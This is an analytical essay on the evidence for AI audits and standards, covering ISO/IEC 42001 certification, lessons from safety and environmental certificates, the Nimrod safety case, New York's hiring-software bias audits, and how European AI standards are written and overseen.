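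*CEDAR-42001* (2026) adds a separate diagnosis of a system's security to the findings of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and applies the method retrospectively to a Cruise robotaxi incident. This can show whether the method covers a known failure, but it is weak evidence that the method would have prevented it, because anyone who applies it afterwards already knows what went wrong.

A proper comparison would be difficult even now. Suppose researchers compared 100 certified AI companies with 100 similar uncertified ones, and the uncertified companies averaged one serious incident each per year. If certification prevented a fifth of incidents, the researchers would expect 80 incidents a year in the certified group and 100 in the uncertified group. But a gap of 20 or more would also arise by chance about one year in six if certification had no effect. Certified companies may also keep better records,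 so they could report more incidents while causing fewer.

### What older certificates achieved

The most encouraging result concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They also matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes over time. They estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases serious enough for a worker to need a different job or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

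A certified supplier is likely to be safer, either because certification improved it or because it was already careful, so a buyer benefits from both effects. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory should count only the improvement. If every workplace had to obtain a certificate, the certificate would no longer identify the careful ones, and reluctant companies might improve less than those that volunteered.

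Selection doesn't always favour the better companies. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied the environmental standard ISO 14001 at 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 held certificates. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of air pollution rules. The certified facilities were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. (The paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for the whole sample, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

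They estimate that certification had a much larger effect, about 25 days a year. Their statistical model first predicts which facilities will join, then adjusts the comparison for the reasons they joined. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek a certificate, and frequent inspections also made joining more likely. Under the model, the certified facilities would have been in breach roughly 19 per cent of the time without certification.

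Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustments rather than from a gap in the raw figures. Potoski and Prakash also found a benefit from certification with several other models, which is reassuring. But all the models used the same observational data, and some facilities may have joined other environmental programmes that produced part of the benefit.

Obeying the rules is also not quite the same as polluting less. In *Covenants with weak swords*, the same researchers studied emissions from more than 3,000 facilities and found that the certified ones cut their pollution more than the others. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) studied toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment, and their results point to a benefit for large firms.

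Other voluntary programmes have done worse. Potoski and Prakash recount that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also relied on a management system but didn't appear to reduce its members' emissions. Electric utilities that joined a federal climate programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions no more than utilities that stayed out. Studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results, and some small studies of OHSAS 18001 found no reliable fall in injuries.

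A certificate may also do little for a harm that its standard doesn't address. ISO 9001, for example, covers product quality rather than worker safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched California companies that adopted it with similar companies that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster, but their injury rates fell only slightly and their total injury costs didn't fall.

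### How far do these results apply to AI?

They give some reason to expect a benefit from ISO/IEC 42001. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the standard has the same basic structure as ISO 9001, with similar requirements for leadership, planning and audits. AI companies also make ordinary management mistakes, such as releasing a model that nobody approved, and a management system should help with those.

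Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved at 211 certified American manufacturers, and improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part could quickly spread to others. This is mildly encouraging because many AI systems fit that description, though a factory with interdependent machines may have little in common with a language model.

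There are also several reasons for doubt. Safety managers already know how to prevent many workplace injuries, for instance by putting a guard on a saw, so a management system mainly has to make sure somebody does it. But some machine learning failures have no known sufficient remedy. A company could discover such a failure, assign someone to fix it, review progress every month and still have it a year later.

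The company's incentives may differ too. It sees its own injured workers and usually bears some of the cost, but a job applicant whom its software unfairly rejects may never find out. Pollution also harms outsiders, and ISO 14001 still seems to have helped, but the facilities studied already faced inspectors and legally binding rules. Potoski and Prakash don't claim the standard would have worked under weaker rules. In Europe, most of the binding rules for high-risk AI won't apply until December 2027 or later.

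Even if the 20 per cent figure carried over exactly, it would be small compared with the tenfold difference in miss rates that two certified forklift makers could have. A camera that misses one person in 100 would still miss one in 125.

The evidence may also come late. ISO published ISO 14001 in 1996, and Potoski and Prakash's study appeared nine years later. Viswanathan and colleagues published their results on OHSAS 18001 after ISO 45001 had replaced it. At the pace of the ISO 14001 research, a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 would appear around 2032, when the AI models it covered would be long out of date.

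### Assurance cases and the loss of a Nimrod

There is less evidence that assurance cases make systems safer than there is for management certificates, even though an assurance case deals with a particular system and so might seem more likely to help. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reported on a workshop about this problem for safety-critical software. They argued that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if nobody collects data on the results.

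Graydon and Holloway later reviewed methods for calculating how much confidence an assurance argument deserves, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). The inventors had rarely tested their methods through controlled experiments or historical studies. They usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway found other examples in which the methods gave implausible answers.

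For example, suppose a simple method averages the scores for ten pieces of evidence about a forklift's safety. If nine score 0.95 and the tenth, a test of the brakes, scores zero, the average is still about 0.86. A reader might take that as a good result even though the forklift can't stop. Their review shows that a number attached to a written argument may mean very little, not that written arguments are useless.

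The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The safety case should have identified this danger, but the inquiry found the work rushed and full of errors. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and its customer, the Ministry of Defence, didn't realise how much remained unfinished. Many people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork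 to complete.

That flying record was weaker evidence than it looked because engineers had added equipment to the hot duct system around 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in 1989. The safety team could therefore learn little from the early years about the aircraft it was assessing. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing two years of safe use for a model that it retrained last month.

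An independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, also missed the errors. The ministry had hired QinetiQ, so it didn't depend on BAE for its fee and was free to object. But the inquiry found that it had failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check the work properly.

Haddon-Cave still didn't recommend abandoning safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wanted future safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by people close to the equipment. He also wanted them to be called "risk cases", because the word "safety" had encouraged authors to try to prove that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangers. This seems a fair reading of the accident, although we can't learn from one inquiry how often good safety cases prevent accidents or how often bad ones go unnoticed.

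### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare example of compulsory AI audits in practice. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to choose candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

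For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, much as job seekers might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them, because it applies only if the employer gives the software's output enough weight. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which has to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

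Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, a suspiciously good result. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Those who work in auditing said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

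Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and 40 of them fall below 0.8. If employers publish 20 of the 60 good results and only one of the 40 bad ones, then 20 of the 21 published results, or 95 per cent, will be good, compared with 60 per cent of all results. This could happen even if every audit were accurate.

Employers have a reason not to disclose a poor ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a lawsuit might cost more, and the fine deters only employers who expect the city to notice.

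The New York State Comptroller examined how the responsible city agency enforced New York City's AI hiring law in its first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. The agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, though some companies may have had more than one.

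Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency defended its enforcement by saying it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to investigate why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. This is a serious gap, because rejected applicants usually have no way of knowing that software led to the rejection.

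Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The briefing covers the agency's work as a whole, so it doesn't show that the hiring audits have improved.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. A biased program can then reject fewer people. But the people who read the applications instead may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require an audit of them.

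### Who pays the auditor?

In New York, employers choose and pay their auditors, and companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their certifiers. Certifiers may not advise the clients they certify, but they still want to keep those clients. DNV has another commercial interest because it sells a method that it wrote.

Evidence from pollution audits suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Null Compliance* cites several studies of false reporting, including an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013 on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

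The researchers chose a group of plants at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors then falsely reported compliance at far fewer plants, and the plants cut their pollution. The random choice of plants makes this stronger evidence than the studies of certificates, because careful plants couldn't select themselves into the new system.

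The same reform would be harder to apply to AI because auditors often have no agreed test to repeat, whereas a second inspector can hold a probe in the same chimney. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that New York's rules give auditors much of the choice over how to gain access to the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow an audit to exclude some periods of past data if the report discloses this. Repeat measurements would work best if the test and the data were fixed first.

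### When the measure misses the harm

An honest auditor can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. The hiring software makes these choices:

| | Qualified people shortlisted | Unqualified people shortlisted | Total shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Women | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 45 of 100 |

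A qualified man has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the shortlist and a qualified woman only 60 per cent. The impact ratio for women still looks fine, at 45 divided by 50, or 0.9, because the software shortlists more unqualified women than unqualified men. That makes up some of the difference but doesn't help the qualified women it rejected.

A program that chose applicants at random would do even better on this measure. With enough applicants, all of its impact ratios would be close to 1, although it would be useless for finding qualified people.

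New York's law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject most older applicants without affecting its audit. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and *Null Compliance* found that a fifth of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. The exclusion is statistically justified, because a ratio based on three people is very unreliable, but it removes some of the people the law was meant to protect. Pooling several years of data might solve part of the problem, provided the software hadn't changed much over that period.

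Auditors have noticed such problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list difficulties with the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and its use of impact ratios. They work for a firm that sells a broader kind of bias audit, so they would benefit from stricter rules, but the example above suggests that their criticism is sound.

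A yearly audit also goes out of date when the vendor retrains the model, but the employer can keep displaying the old result until the next audit.

### What defenders reply

Defenders of these documents can point out that most of the failures above come from work done badly or not at all. BAE's safety case left most hazards open or unclassified, and most New York employers in the study published no audit. Neither example shows that a complete safety case or a published audit has no value.

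This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A document has to work for the companies that will use it, including those that are busy or would prefer not to find a problem. A regulator gains little by requiring a method that is safe only when used by people who would have been careful without it.

Another defence is that the work changes how people think. *Null Compliance* criticises New York's law but concludes that it can make employers stop and measure what their tools do, and ask whether they need them. A team writing an assurance case might discover a missing test while trying to explain why its evidence is sufficient. These benefits are plausible but hard to verify, because they wouldn't necessarily appear in any published report.

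Several of the proposed safeguards would cost fairly little. *Null Compliance* suggests that a law should cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight an employer says it gives to the score, so that employers couldn't avoid the law by describing their decisions differently. It also proposes that employers send audits in a common format to a central register, which would make a missing report much easier to notice. It suggests a minimum impact ratio as well, though the hiring example shows that a tool could meet it and still treat qualified women unfairly.

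Other safeguards depend on someone having the skill and time to look closely. The Comptroller recommended that the city interview companies, watch demonstrations of their tools and examine the underlying documents. A regulator could also repeat a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If it repeats one audit in 20, a company that hides a bad result has a 5 per cent chance of being caught each year, so the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the company's gain to deter it.

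## Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

Experts in the joint committee JTC 21 write European AI standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. The committee's membership list isn't public. Companies and consultancies seem to supply a large share of the experts, though nobody has published a reliable count. The national bodies sell the finished texts, but since a 2024 court ruling the European Commission has also had to disclose cited standards on request.

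### How someone joins the committee

If the hiring-software company from earlier sections were German, it would pay a fee to join DIN, the German standards body, and ask to take part in its AI committee. Each country has such a "mirror committee", which agrees on the national position and can send experts to JTC 21.

Experts draft the standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers rather than for their country. They work by consensus, which here means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. Reaching consensus can take a long time. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) counts more than 1,300 comments on a committee draft about risk management and more than 1,100 on the draft that became EN 18286.

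National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. In 2025, for example, they voted 21 to 0, with five abstentions, to accept a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. Before the final vote on a European standard, a public enquiry lets anyone in a member country comment, even people who haven't joined their national body.

EU law also recognises four organisations that speak for groups with less money. SBS represents small businesses, ANEC consumers, ECOS environmental groups and ETUC trade unions. They can attend, comment and lead groups, but they can't vote. For example, ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026) shows that in January ANEC recorded its disagreement with a draft standard for reclined cradles and infant swings, and supported a proposal for a second vote on it.

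DNV's recommended practice went through a much shorter process. DNV wrote it, invited comments in a global hearing and decided for itself what to change. Responsibility for the content therefore clearly lies with DNV, whereas EN 18286 is the work of many people whose employers are mostly unknown to the public. But it matters more who writes a cited European standard, because following one is the easiest way for most providers to comply with the AI Act.

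### Why large companies have an advantage

Staff time is probably a bigger burden than the membership fee. If following one working group takes a day a week, that is 2 per cent of a ten-person start-up's working time, compared with 0.0002 per cent for a company with 100,000 employees.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes other obstacles. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that taking part in meetings and consolidating all the feedback was a full-time job. The EU helps fund this work with yearly grants that, according to the European Commission, average €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. These grants must cover every subject on which the organisations follow standards, from toys to machinery.

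A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. With branches in ten countries, it could help form ten national positions, while the German start-up helps form one. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from different countries defending their shared employer's comments. Consultants make such patterns harder to see, because they don't have to declare publicly who pays them.

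An officer in one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. A company that can supply a ready-made draft, perhaps based on its own internal policy, may therefore have more influence than one would expect from its number of seats.

Some of the drafting also happens in ISO and IEC. More than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of the seven editors worked for companies. The four recognised organisations have no automatic place in ISO and IEC, so they may not see a text until others have settled its structure.

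Even so, the large companies lost what seems to have been the committee's biggest argument. According to an expert who sits on both the European and the international committee, American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, after more than a year's delay. Some interviewees suspected that companies deliberately caused delays to keep the work at international level. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, ETUC reports, Commission officials blamed the delays mainly on a shortage of technical expertise. The suspicion could still be right, but the study offers no direct evidence for it.

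### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat didn't answer the observatory's request for one. The researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had described as members, and checked sources such as speakers' profiles. They found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
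| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, usually one per firm. Nearly a quarter worked for American ones, including four people at Microsoft and four at IBM. The corporate share was similar in the national committees that publish their membership. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives it as 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands.

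The study acknowledges that its list is incomplete but states that there is no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership. That seems too confident, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee and civil servants may not. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the list omits 57 members, and companies and consultancies together could have held anywhere from 39 per cent of the seats (if none of the 57 belonged to them) to 68 per cent (if all did).

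In that January 2025 response, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said that civil society was better represented than in other work on product safety. But thirteen months later it told the Ombudsman that a survey of the committee had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

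This may be because of how the survey classified consultants. If it counted them as independents, the observatory's data would give a similar result, since the 24 consultants, 23 academics, 13 people from civil society and 29 others add up to 89 of the 143, or 62 per cent. CEN and CENELEC keep the survey results on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check the categories or how many members replied.

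### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, so the complaint was about how the Commission supervises CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. The observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

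The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions. She also asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. In January the Commission had said it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the bodies produced them. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

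The European Commission replied in February 2026 and now confirmed that it was responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the process and for checking the final drafts. Seven of its officials had registered with JTC 21 as observers, who could not vote or help with the drafting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. For earlier laws the Commission had used outside consultants from Ernst & Young, a firm that also has people on JTC 21, but for AI it relies on its own staff.

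The Commission resisted most of the observatory's demands. It argued that minutes and drafts have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that the rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it is a weak reason to keep affiliations secret. CEN and CENELEC could publish a list of employers, with or without personal names, and every company could keep its seat. Some national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

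The Commission also said that it couldn't itself see who employed the experts. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person, so an official might be unable to check whether seven delegates who agreed all worked for the same company.

CEN and CENELEC said that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on them, but that the public enquiry is open to everyone. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which then had about 500 subscribers.

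The reply didn't satisfy the Ombudsman on transparency. On 30 April, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of each standard before approval, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later, in *Commission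 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman found the Commission's supervision acceptable and responded to the observatory's main complaint about secrecy with advice. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow that advice, and the Commission has limited power over how private bodies run their meetings.

### Two court rulings and the price of a standard

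The first ruling concerned a building in Ireland whose floors cracked after James Elliott Construction used a supplier's crushed stone. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. An Irish court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Court could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it. In 2016 the Court answered that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the work in detail, which Anjinho later quoted.

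People have to buy standards, which is awkward if those standards are part of the law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for the release of nickel, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them. The judges didn't decide whether standards can have copyright protection, or whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman's inquiry explored the second question.

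In its February reply, the Commission accepted that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but only once it has published their references in the Official Journal. It published the reference for EN 18286 in October 2026. Readers can now buy that standard from a national standards body or ask the Commission for access, which by its own reasoning it should grant.

Access on request is still much less convenient than a free download. The Commission is normally supposed to answer within 15 working days, but it answered the observatory's 12 May 2025 request for documents about JTC 21 on 28 August. Recipients may also be unable to republish their copies, because the EU's access rules leave copyright in place. The text that anyone can read immediately still appears to be the October 2025 draft, so a rejected job applicant checking what the employer's supplier should have done could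 easily rely on an outdated clause.

Selling standards helps pay for the system that produces them. If standards were free and the national bodies raised membership fees to replace the lost income, more people could read the standards but fewer small organisations could afford to help write them. Public money could replace that income instead, which seems reasonable for texts with legal effect.

### Should engineers decide how much bias is acceptable?

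Harmonised standards have long covered matters such as the flammability of toys. The AI Act is the first EU law to also use them for fundamental rights. Giorgi accepts that standards are useful for technical details, but told Corporate Europe Observatory that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations".

An example shows why the line is hard to draw. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 places on a shortlist, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold the licence that the job requires. If software shortlists exactly the licensed applicants, it selects 60 men and 40 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.67, below the traditional warning threshold of 0.8. To reach 0.8 with the same number of places, the software would have to replace five licensed men with five unlicensed women.

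A standard could require equal accuracy for licensed men and women, or a ratio of at least 0.8. This software would pass the first test and fail the second. Which test is fairer depends partly on why fewer women have the licence, for example whether training schools turned them away. Statisticians can explain the consequences of each choice, but statistical expertise isn't enough to decide which one society should prefer. The AI Act requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't set a measure or a limit.

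*Standardised bias?* describes the resulting dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. They can answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek consensus among groups that want different things, which may be impossible while the science of detecting bias is unsettled.

The Commission replies that legislators set the essential requirements and standards only fill in the technical detail. It assesses each standard before citing it, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. It also says that fundamental rights experts from organisations such as Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, take part in the drafting.

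The Commission's review can stop a standard that clearly undercuts the law, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act is good evidence of that. But the Commission also says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If the Act allows either of the two fairness tests, the Commission could approve whichever one the committee chose, so its review wouldn't make that choice democratic.

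The Commission's checklist doesn't solve the problem. One criterion is that a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, yet a committee can hardly turn "appropriate" measures against bias into a reproducible test without interpreting the term. Another is that requirements should concern the product, not the provider's competence or resources. But EN 18286 is largely about the provider, as Article 17 requires, so the Commission must already have applied the checklist flexibly.

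Many standards avoid the choice by prescribing a process. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned that a company could then "tick all the boxes" while the harm remained. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that focusing on process makes outcomes harder to enforce. A process can still help if it makes the choice visible. For example, a standard could require the hiring company to publish which fairness test it used, why it chose that test, and the result on the other test. Applicants, equality bodies and courts could then challenge the decision.

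The unions and consumer bodies are still taking part. ETUC leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, ANEC has experts in every working group, and SBS convenes the group that produced EN 18286. Giorgi said standards should benefit rights, for instance by specifying who receives a report of discriminatory treatment and who must read it. Civil-society experts told the observatory they were making a positive difference in the drafting. Dornier was more cautious, saying participation had increased but its effect would be clear only after the votes. The separate standard on bias, prEN 18283, doesn't appear to have reached a final vote.
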